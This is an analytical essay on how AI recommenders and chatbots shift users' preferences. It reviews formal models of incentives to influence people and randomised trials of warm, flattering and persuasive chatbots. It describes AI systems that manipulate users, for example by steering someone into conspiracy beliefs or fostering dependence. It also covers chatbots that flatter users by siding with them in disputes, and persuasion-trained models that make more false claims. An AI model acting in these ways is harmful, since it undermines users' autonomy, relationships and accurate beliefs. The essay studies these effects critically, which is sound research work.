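One way to model changing preferences is to make θ part of the ordinary state and use one reward function that depends on it. The obvious such function scores each moment by what the person wants at that moment, but there are several other choices. Carroll and colleagues also prove that an ordinary MDP can represent any chosen way of scoring a whole history, by storing the history in the state and giving the entire reward at the end, but somebody still has to choose how to score it.

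### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he stays as he was or, if he had already become a conspiracy theorist, returns to his earlier state. Bob scores each step as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
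|---|---|---|
| By Bob's natural preferences | 10 | −100 |
| By his preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the developers train the system to maximise the reward Bob feels at each step. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still has his natural preferences when he sees it, and later ones score +100.

| Horizon | Total if the system never influences Bob | Total if it always does |
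|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob lowers the total reward by 110 points at the first step and raises it by 90 at each later step, so influence produces a higher total than no influence if there are at least three steps. Judged by Bob's natural preferences, ten steps of conspiracy theories are worth −1,000, but the total uses those preferences only at the first step.

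The scores can show whether the influence is acceptable only if natural Bob and the conspiracy theorist both report honestly on a common scale. If natural Bob thought the outcome was worse than his score of −100 suggests, he could lower that score. With a horizon of ten steps, giving the first step anything below −800 would prevent the influence. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and so on without end. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

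Another of their examples shows how much the result depends on the scoring scale. The person scores inaction 5 and influence 0 before being influenced, and 25 and 20 afterwards. Both versions of the person prefer inaction by five points at every step. Yet over ten steps, inaction earns 50, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. A system that maximizes the total score therefore changes the person against the wishes of both versions, because the changed version gives higher scores to everything. Some people may think this is right if the extra 20 points represent real happiness, but the points may only mean that the person now uses the scale differently. Carroll and colleagues would respect the shared preference for inaction in either case.

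The paper also gives a more cheerful example with the same mathematics as Bob's. An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but energised Diana does, even for times when she is tired. Many people who object to what happens to Bob will be less troubled by the nudges, but any formula that uses only the rewards and probabilities must treat the two cases alike. A reviewer who wants to approve the trainer and reject the conspiracy feed needs information that the model leaves out, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false.

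### The reluctant poet

If a system is trained to score everything by Bob's initial preferences, it gains nothing from making him easier to please, and it leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the system will keep him one. If he loses interest in conspiracy theories, it will draw him back to them, because it is still serving the preferences he started with.

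Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also favour changing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of the would-be poet. In their version, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he never starts. If his AI assistant motivates him, he becomes a poet but hates it, and he scores each step of his new life at −10. By his initial preferences, the assistant should motivate him to write and keep him writing indefinitely.

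The assistant is trying to get Derek the life he wanted, and living that life changes his preferences, though the assistant doesn't aim to change them. Earlier research on AI incentives would often call this change an accidental side effect. Carroll and colleagues say the assistant has an incentive to influence him, because every optimal policy for this objective changes his preferences from what they would otherwise have been.

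They think the assistant behaves badly here. Someone who takes unconditional desires as seriously as Parfit does might partly disagree, since Derek wanted to be a poet whether or not he enjoyed it. But it is harder to defend an assistant that keeps ignoring him for the rest of his life, and nothing in the objective would make it stop.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, R(θ, t) is the reward for what happens at step t, evaluated using cognitive state θ. The sums run over all steps up to the horizon, and the system maximises their expected value.

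| Objective | Formula | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | Σ R(θ_H, t) | People judge best in hindsight | Turns Bob into one even with a single step, scoring 100 against 10 |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ₀, t) | A system that ignores later preferences won't try to change them | Makes Derek a miserable poet |
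| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × R(θ, t) | People should be free to change as they would have anyway | Makes Derek a poet too, since he would have kept his ambition |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t), using only policies under which θ evolves as it would under inaction | Real-time reward is safe if influence is impossible | Leaves Diana on the couch |
| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t) for the current step only | A system that can't see the future won't manipulate it | Serves clickbait |
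| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t) for one chosen θ* | Some perspective may be the right one | Somebody has to choose θ*, and choosing ambitious Derek makes him a poet |
| ParetoUD | Any policy that no reachable θ rates below inaction and that can't be improved for one θ without harming another | Nobody should be worse off by any of their own standards | Often permits only inaction |

Optimizing real-time reward gives good results for Derek and bad results for Bob. Optimizing initial reward does the opposite, provided that Bob starts out as his natural self. Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy under each objective for five examples and label the results desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. They warn that the labels are their own judgements. Constrained real-time reward is never labelled "undesirable", but this is because its best policy is inaction in all five examples.

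Developers may choose one of these objectives without realising it. A recommender system that learns from each click as it happens comes close to real-time reward. For a chatbot, the objective depends on when users give feedback. If they rate every reply and developers train the system to maximise the total over a conversation, the objective resembles real-time reward. If they rate the conversation once at the end, it resembles final reward, and the chatbot is rewarded for anything that wins the user over before the rating. In the usual training method, people compare finished answers. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward if each step is a word fragment, or to myopic reward if each step is a whole reply, and suggest that it may help explain sycophancy. These comparisons rest on strong simplifications, such as the assumption that the training data reveal the rater's cognitive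 state, so they are more useful for deciding what to test for than for predicting what a particular chatbot will do.

### Long and short horizons

Developers might prevent influence by giving the system a short planning horizon. In training, a system can't learn to carry out a plan that takes longer than its horizon, and even a plan that fits may not pay off before the horizon ends. In Bob's case, a horizon of one or two steps is too short for the system to benefit from influencing him.

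Long horizons are dangerous for the same reason. Theorem 1 in Carroll and colleagues covers a finite setting with two cognitive states, in which each action has a certain outcome and a person who has been influenced can't change back. Let r̄ be the long-run average of real-time reward per step. The theorem says that if

r̄(some policy after influence) − r̄(best policy without influence) > ε

for some positive ε, then every policy that maximises real-time reward over a sufficiently long horizon influences the person. The cost of influence is a fixed amount, whereas the advantage keeps growing. Suppose it costs 1,000 points to win a user over and the gain is only half a point per video. Influence pays after 2,000 videos, which somebody who watches ten a day will reach in under seven months. (Bob's case isn't strictly covered, because inaction turns him back, but the arithmetic works the same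 way.)

A system with a short planning horizon can miss harms as well as benefits. In an invented example, a user scores a news story 5 and clickbait 8, but feels cheated after the clickbait and scores the next item 1 if it is news and 0 if it is more clickbait. A system that looks one step ahead picks clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. A system that looks two steps ahead picks news, because the two scores total at least 10 if it opens with news and at most 9 if it opens with clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, this problem was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They also point out that a longer horizon gives a system time to discover how to make people addicted.

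Choosing an intermediate horizon isn't safe either. In one of their constructed cases, inaction earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence trails 4 to 5 after five steps, leads 10 to 6 after six, and stays ahead through fifteen, where it leads 19 to 15. At sixteen it falls behind again, 15 to 16. They also construct a case in which influence scores higher than inaction at every odd horizon and never at an even one, though they don't expect anything like it in practice.

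A reviewer may not be able to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, based on their predicted effect on how long the user would watch in that session. Suppose a company keeps deploying such a system, collecting data and retraining it. If its predictions are accurate enough and conditions stay the same, the system approaches the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session, as if the company had trained it to plan ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a system's effective horizon is the longest horizon among the metrics it predicts. A reviewer should therefore ask which metrics the system predicts, because a feed that picks each video by the chance that the user will still subscribe next year may be optimizing a year ahead.

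### An approval test without a common scale

Most of the eight objectives tell a system what to maximise. Unambiguous desirability, the "UD" in ParetoUD, can also serve as an approval test. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π by the standards of cognitive state θ. The policy passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ.

This criterion extends the both-standards test to every cognitive state a person might reach, with inaction as the alternative. Carroll and colleagues took the idea from game theory, where a deal has to leave each participant at least as well off as they would be if they stayed out of it. The criterion also needs no common scale, so the generous marker from the earlier example can't distort the result.

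Some influence does meet the criterion. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could talk Taylor into either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the system promoted. But the undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher would all rather have either career than stay stuck, so both policies pass. Neither policy is better than the other by all three sets of preferences, so the criterion lets the system choose Taylor's career arbitrarily. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether there is a fairer way to choose.

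Bob's case is more typical. By his natural preferences, each conspiracy theory is 110 points worse than inaction, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist by the time it appears. One conspiracy theory in a thousand steps is enough to fail the test, and his enthusiasm as a conspiracy theorist can't make up for it. Inaction always passes because it can't be worse than itself, and in Bob's case it is the only option that passes.

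The test is stricter than it looks because a cognitive state counts as reachable if any policy could produce it, including policies the company would never use. Suppose an AI maths tutor is capable of humiliating its pupils until they hate maths. A good tutor wouldn't do this, but a pupil who hates maths is still reachable, and by that pupil's standards an hour of good teaching may be worse than no tutor at all. In that case the good tutor fails the test. If the developers made humiliating replies impossible, that pupil might no longer be reachable and the good tutor could pass. The test therefore tends to become harder as a system gains ways to change people. That seems reasonable, but failing by the standards of a one-in-a-million cognitive state counts as much as failing by those of a state that most users will reach.

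In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran argue that ParetoUD is trivial because inaction always satisfies it. This overstates the problem. Inaction always passes the first part of the criterion, but in Taylor's case it fails the second, since both careers are better by every standard. They are probably right that the criterion would often recommend inaction in practice.

The test can also be too lenient. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one less than he aims for, so an AI system could get him to two by making him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. By his initial preferences, this raises his score from −1 to 0. Once he is anxious, he is miserable and scores the same two units at −5. ParetoUD still selects this policy, because even anxious Charlie would rather drink two units than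 one. His anxiety lowers his score for both amounts, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A test that compares scores only within a cognitive state can't detect that the state itself is unpleasant, though mood sampling could.

### What the model assumes

Carroll and colleagues assume that the developers know every reward function and how each action changes the person. They say this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing an objective is difficult even with perfect knowledge. It does strengthen their argument against the eight objectives. But a reviewer who wants to use unambiguous desirability has to know which cognitive states the person could reach before checking whether the person would object in any of them, and overlooking a state makes the test easier to pass.

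One proposal is to learn the reward functions from many different people. If people in the same cognitive state rate things alike and react alike to the system, a company can predict what one user might become by looking at others who have already changed. A new product hasn't changed anyone yet, so the company has no such people to learn from. A trial would help, but a small one can easily miss a rare cognitive state in which people would reject the system.

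For simplicity, Carroll and colleagues also leave out cognitive states that nobody can reach, such as that of a perfectly informed and rational adviser. Including such a state would add a standard to unambiguous desirability and could supply the θ* of privileged reward, but it wouldn't affect the other six objectives. Leaving it out is sensible if nobody can find out what the ideal adviser would say, but it allows a system to be approved because every version of the person it could produce shares the same mistake.

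People in the model also can't directly express preferences about how they change, because a reward function scores states and actions but not moves from one cognitive state to another. Alice could give a low score to being soothed about her health, but she couldn't object in general to becoming someone who no longer cares about it, however that happened. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that adding such meta-preferences may help to capture autonomy and the legitimacy of influence.

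Finally, the model needs an action that counts as doing nothing. In their clickbait example, this action is serving news, because they expect a feed ranked by user votes to show news by default. They call the choice somewhat arbitrary, but it determines the result. Trusting users score clickbait above news, and disillusioned users score news above clickbait. If news is the default, unambiguous desirability therefore permits only news. If clickbait were the default, any switch to news would be worse by the trusting users' standards, so the same test would permit only clickbait.

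Studies of how ranking algorithms amplify content face the same question. The most common baseline is a feed in reverse chronological order, but researchers have also used other recommender systems, random recommendations and no platform at all. Suppose users' interest in politics after three months would be 7 out of 10 with a new feed, 6 with the old one, 4 with a chronological one and 2 with none. The new feed has raised their interest by one, three or five points, depending on the baseline. The baseline is even less clear for a chatbot, because not answering also affects the user. For example, a companion chatbot that stopped answering would affect someone who had talked to it every night for a year.

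### Penalties and limits on preference change

Developers could keep an ordinary objective and penalise preference change, instead of looking for a perfect objective. Carroll and three other researchers tried this on simulated users in an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They estimated users' preferences from past behaviour, assuming a known rule for how people choose. The table shows the results for recommenders trained in a learned simulation and then scored by the simulated users' true preferences.

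| Standard for scoring the recommendations | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that users have under the recommender | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Initial preferences | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Preferences they would have had with random recommendations | −1.83 | 4.43 |

A company that looked only at current satisfaction would prefer the recommender without the penalty, even though its recommendations had negative value by both of the other standards. The penalty was almost bound to improve those two scores. The more informative result is that it reduced current satisfaction by about 14%.

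The researchers also scored the recommenders by estimated preferences, which are all a real company would have. The penalised recommender still scored higher, but its lead on the three scores combined shrank from about 12 points to 8. The estimates made the unpenalised recommender look better than it was. Real users may be harder to model than simulated ones, which would make a company's errors larger.

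The difference between the first two rows, which is 7.64 points without the penalty and close to zero with it, is one possible measure of preference change. It has the advantage of ignoring changes in taste that don't affect the recommendations. But it subtracts scores under one set of preferences from scores under another, so it needs a common scale, which unambiguous desirability does not require.

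A penalty works only if it is large enough. Suppose the developers deduct a fixed number of points for each step that Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist. With a deduction of 50, influencing him yields a higher total over four or more steps, rather than three or more. With 89, it takes 112 steps. With 90, it never yields a higher total, because Bob as a conspiracy theorist then earns no more points per step than natural Bob. Theorem 1 rests on the same logic, since any advantage left after the penalty eventually outweighs the initial loss.

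In "Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" (2022), Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt try to remove the reward for influence instead of penalizing influence. Developers score the system's actions as though the user's preferences would follow their natural course whatever the system did, as in natural-shifts reward. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's preferences, but it may still change them by accident. For example, a feed might show angry posts because they suit what a user already likes, and so make the user angrier. According to Carroll and colleagues, Farquhar and his co-authors call a setting stable if such accidents are mostly harmless. Carroll and colleagues' own simulated recommender system suggests that many real settings aren't stable.

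Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence in *Constructive Alignment* applies to accidental and deliberate changes alike. They compare the expected preferences under a policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀ at each time t:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here d measures distance. The sum of Δ(t) over all steps must stay within a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a maximum δ. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and it doesn't discuss some of the formula's consequences.

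Δ(t) measures how far the person is from the baseline, not how far they have moved since the previous step, so δ does not limit the speed of change, although it is meant to. If δ is 5, the limit permits a change of 5 overnight but forbids a change of 6 spread over ten years. Limiting speed would require a separate condition on the change from one step to the next. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. A shift of one point that lasts for 100 steps uses 100 points, as much as a shift of 50 that lasts for two. This may be appropriate when the change is harmful, but it also penalises a tutor for giving pupils a lasting interest in a subject.

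Averaging causes a worse problem. Suppose a feed is equally likely to move a politically neutral user five points to the left or five to the right, and that the user would otherwise have stayed neutral. The expected position is still neutral, so Δ is zero and the feed passes, although it always moves the user. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence, because it compares the probabilities of entire sequences of cognitive states rather than their averages. A company could do the same, but it would have to estimate much more.

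The measure of distance also matters. If preferences are a list of numbers, Kanwal and Tran suggest ordinary geometric distance or the sum of the differences. If they are probabilities, there are standard measures for comparing distributions. If nobody can observe them, the company can compare what people would do in a fixed situation. None of these measures shows which changes are important. A four-point rise in someone's liking for jazz counts as a bigger change than a three-point fall in their wish to see friends, unless somebody gives friendship more weight. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values, and a company could set a tighter limit on changes in values than on changes in wants. It would have to decide how tight to make that limit and whether a change for the better should count against the budget.

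All these proposals favour whatever the baseline contains. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline works for preventing manipulation but fails where people are already on a harmful course, as with addiction, discrimination or violence. A chatbot that helps gamblers quit is meant to make its users' preferences very different from what they would otherwise have been, and a strict limit on that difference would stop it before they had recovered.

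## Randomised trials of chatbots that flatter, befriend or persuade

In the formal models, the effect of each of a system's actions on its user is already known. For a real chatbot, the most reliable way to measure that effect is a randomised trial. Several research teams have run such trials with chatbots that befriend, flatter or persuade. Most measured more than one outcome that might matter to a reviewer, such as enjoyment and mental health, so their results also show whether different criteria would have led to the same decision.

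### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it again). The two usually go together, but in Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use can increase wanting without increasing liking. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether chatbots that behave like friends can also increase wanting without increasing liking.

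They first needed a precise way to set how friendly a chatbot was. Written instructions are hard to grade finely, and users can override them by asking the chatbot to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues instead used a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activations while it processed text. To find the right numbers, they assembled thousands of pairs of replies. One reply in each pair sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing feelings or claiming personal experiences, while the other kept its distance. They then adjusted the vector v until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. If h stands for the activations at one layer, the steered model continues from

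h + λv

where λ is the dose. A dose of 0 leaves the model as it was, 1 gives the warmest version in the trial and −1 the coldest.

In a preliminary experiment with 297 people, higher doses made the chatbot seem steadily friendlier with little loss of coherence. They also raised its score on sycophancy tests, from about 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The main trial used a narrower range of doses, but its warm versions were probably more flattering as well as friendlier, and the design can't separate the effects of flattery and friendliness.

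The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, to emotional topics or UK policy debates, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the warm versions (positive doses) with the cold ones (negative doses). Differences are in points on a scale from 0 to 100 unless stated otherwise.

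| Measure | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful, over the month | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
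| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (no reliable difference) |

All the comparisons in the table are randomised. A company that tested only one conversation would have found the warm versions much more engaging. Most of that advantage had gone by the twentieth conversation, because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. If both trends continued at the same rate, the advantage would disappear after about eleven more sessions, but the trial ended too early to show whether it does.

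Wanting, by contrast, increased. Participants' sadness that their conversations were finished for the week rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and rose faster the warmer the chatbot. Over the same weeks, they felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and this decline was also faster with warmer versions. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so some of it may reflect the coming loss rather than an attachment that had been growing all month.

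Kirk and colleagues also used a behavioural measure. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The warm and cold versions didn't differ reliably on average, partly because many people said goodbye even to the coldest version.

The clearest evidence that the warm chatbots shaped preferences is that, after a month, people with warm versions expected to seek more AI companionship than people with cold ones. Whether that was good for them depends on the criterion. They enjoyed their conversations more, even at the end of the month, but on average they did no better or worse on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial was large enough to rule out all but very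 small average effects.

At the end of the month, discussing emotional matters had left people with slightly worse emotional health than debating policy did (by 0.06 standard deviations), although they rated the chatbot as somewhat more likeable.

Averages can hide people who respond differently, so Kirk and colleagues estimated trends in liking and wanting for each participant. Wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of them. This figure includes people with cold chatbots, so it doesn't show how many cases warmth caused. In the randomised comparison, there was one extra case for every 23 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that the pattern occurred in about 25% of people with warm chatbots and 21% of those with cold ones. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot,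 compared with people who debated policy with a cold one, or about 27% against 18%.

Kirk and colleagues call this pattern a signal of "dependency formation", which may be too strong. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it groups a person whose sadness rose slightly and whose enjoyment fell slightly with someone in real distress. Participants were also paid to talk to the chatbot every weekday, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have kept returning after they stopped enjoying it.

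Kirk and colleagues also randomised the dose in a separate study, in which 1,506 people had one session with a chatbot and answered further questions about five weeks later. The warm version had no detectable effect on people's health or on their intention to seek AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so differences between the two studies are weaker evidence than differences within each. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. People who debated policy for a month also had slightly better emotional health than people who had a single session, but people who discussed their emotions for a month did not. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take time away from activities that are better for people.

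The studies are also hard to compare on health and future intentions, because participants who had the chatbot for a month answered these questions on their last day with it, while the others had been without one for a month. Any difference could reflect how recently people had used the chatbot as well as how often.

Kirk and colleagues' main trial also leaves the two-app problem unsolved, because each participant used only one version. Ratings of the cold chatbots rose, which may mean that people came to enjoy them or that they came to expect less of a chatbot. Moving some participants to another version after a month would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The researchers asked people beforehand what kind of assistant they would like and whether relationships between people and AI were acceptable. They used the answers as statistical controls, but a reviewer could also use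 such answers to check whether the people who came to want more AI companionship had originally disapproved of it.

Enjoyment, attachment and desire for future companionship were all highest at a moderate dose of warmth, 0.5, and lower with the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same kind of warmth, and the median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28. A company that adjusted its chatbot's warmth to please users would therefore tend to move towards the level that also produced the most attachment. The trial used a steered version of Llama-3.1-70B, which is much smaller than leading models, so the peak may be at a different dose for a more capable chatbot.

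### People who talk to ChatGPT for longer

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured time spent, loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

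The engaging voice scored highest on engagement, with people using it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Across all versions, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised slightly less. A reviewer's verdict would therefore depend on whether they judged welfare by people's feelings or by their friendships. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show that the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the change of season as other possible causes.

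In the same trial, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and with less human contact, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting levels. This often-cited finding can't show that cutting down would help, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may become lonelier and talk to a chatbot more. The finding is still a good reason to run a trial that randomly limits people's use.

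The reported differences between voice and text also call for caution. In their March 2025 analysis, Fang and colleagues find that voice users did slightly better than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But the assigned version affected how long people talked. Someone who types to a chatbot for six minutes a day may be unusually keen on chatbots, while six minutes was about average with the engaging voice. Holding time constant therefore compares different kinds of people and loses some of the benefit of random assignment. Fang and colleagues also first measured dependence after a week of use, so any change during that week is missing.

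### Advice that takes the user's side

Friendliness and sycophancy rose together in Kirk and colleagues' model, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy separately. They were interested in chatbots that approve of what a user has done, as opposed to ones that agree with a factual error. Across 11 models, they found that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the person asking for advice was in the wrong. The models nevertheless took that person's side in 51% of cases. (These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which for general advice questions was under a third of a typical model's replies.)

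Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of the supportive version compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

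| | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Yet people rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. A company that relied on user ratings would choose the version that made people less willing to repair their relationships. OpenAI faced a similar conflict in 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable.

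Cheng and colleagues judge the lower willingness to make amends as harmful by an outside standard. They didn't measure whether users, or the people they had quarrelled with, were better off a month later. The standard has some support for the imagined disputes, because many readers had agreed that the person was in the wrong. It has less support for the live chats. In an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked people to recall ambiguous conflicts so that they had room to change their minds. Some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for. A woman who is always apologising to a domineering brother, for example, might be better off with a chatbot that tells her to stop.

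There is a better argument that sycophancy fails users by their own standards. People often ask for advice because they want an outside view, and many participants described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If they wanted an honest opinion and wrongly believed they had received one, their high ratings rest on a factual mistake and would carry less weight under the informed-preference standard. This reasoning does not apply to someone who knowingly asks for comfort after a quarrel.

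Flattery can be hard to recognise because it can sound impartial. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, and the model answered that these actions seemed "to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship beyond money. In the experiments, changing the tone didn't weaken the flattery's effect. Participants trusted advice less when told that an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much, so a notice saying "AI wrote this" wouldn't be an adequate safeguard in this case.

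The experiments also had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with criticism because, they say, participants often took neutral replies as approval. The difference of 0.49 in the live chats could therefore mean that flattery made people less willing to make amends, that criticism made them more willing, or both. A group that wrote about the conflict without getting any advice would have been closer to the no-system baseline. Apart from the letters, which nobody had to send, the outcomes are intentions that people stated straight after one interaction.

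*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng published in Science in July 2026, criticises the paper. Meng accepts that training a model on user preferences will tend to make it agree with people even when disagreement would serve them better. But Meng questions the comparison with human advisers, because highly rated comments from strangers may be a poor guide to ordinary conversation, where people flatter each other too. According to Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng adds that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

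Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right human comparison depends on the chatbot's role, and that users often expect one chatbot to be an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion. They compared chatbots with people who had no stake in the dispute because users often regard AI as neutral, and they found similar results with online workers instead of Reddit readers. They concede that close friends might respond differently. This seems a fair defence for chatbots that people consult as advisers, but it also confirms that the experiments are better evidence about an adviser's conduct than about users' welfare. You might be worse off without friends who always take your side, even though they may be bad judges of your quarrels.

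### Persuasion and accuracy

Kirk's and Cheng's teams studied how chatbots influence people while offering company or advice, but other researchers have instructed chatbots to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than a model's size or its use of personal information. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also reduced accuracy.

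A company that rewarded its chatbot for changing minds would therefore tend to make it less truthful, even if nobody asked it to lie. The study measured attitudes and accuracy, neither of which directly measures welfare. It is hard to judge from people's preferences whether they are better off for supporting a new policy on, say, rail fares, because the conversation has just changed the relevant preference. Accuracy is easier to judge because it doesn't depend on which side people end up on.

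*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared more recent models with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI arguing for it. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to the AI raised agreement by about 14 points out of 100. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition raised it by about 8 points, or 10 after coaching. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

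The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling they had learned a lot. A satisfaction survey would therefore fail to detect the errors and might even record them as learning.

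Hearing more claims may not leave people better informed. Suppose the slow version is accurate 90% of the time and the fast version 80% (invented figures). The slow version's 12 claims would include about 11 true and one false, while the fast version's 37 would include about 30 true and seven false. Listeners to the fast version would hear nearly three times as many truths but about six times as many falsehoods. To find out whether the fast version helped, a reviewer would have to test what people believed afterwards, because counting the chatbot's errors doesn't show which claims people remembered or accepted.

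The same paper measured behaviour as well as attitudes, though the stakes were low. After talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7. An individual welfare criterion can misjudge this kind of influence. A reviewer who counted only the donors' money would reject the chatbot, even though children may benefit and many donors might be glad they gave.

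Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after their conversations, people who had talked to the AI fundraiser were no more generous in a new donation decision than those who had talked to a human one, and neither group gave detectably more than the control group. A reviewer who measures preferences on the day of the conversation will therefore find a much larger change than one who waits until the following year. But participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, and their conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, so the results don't show what would happen if a chatbot that people consult every day kept returning to the same point.

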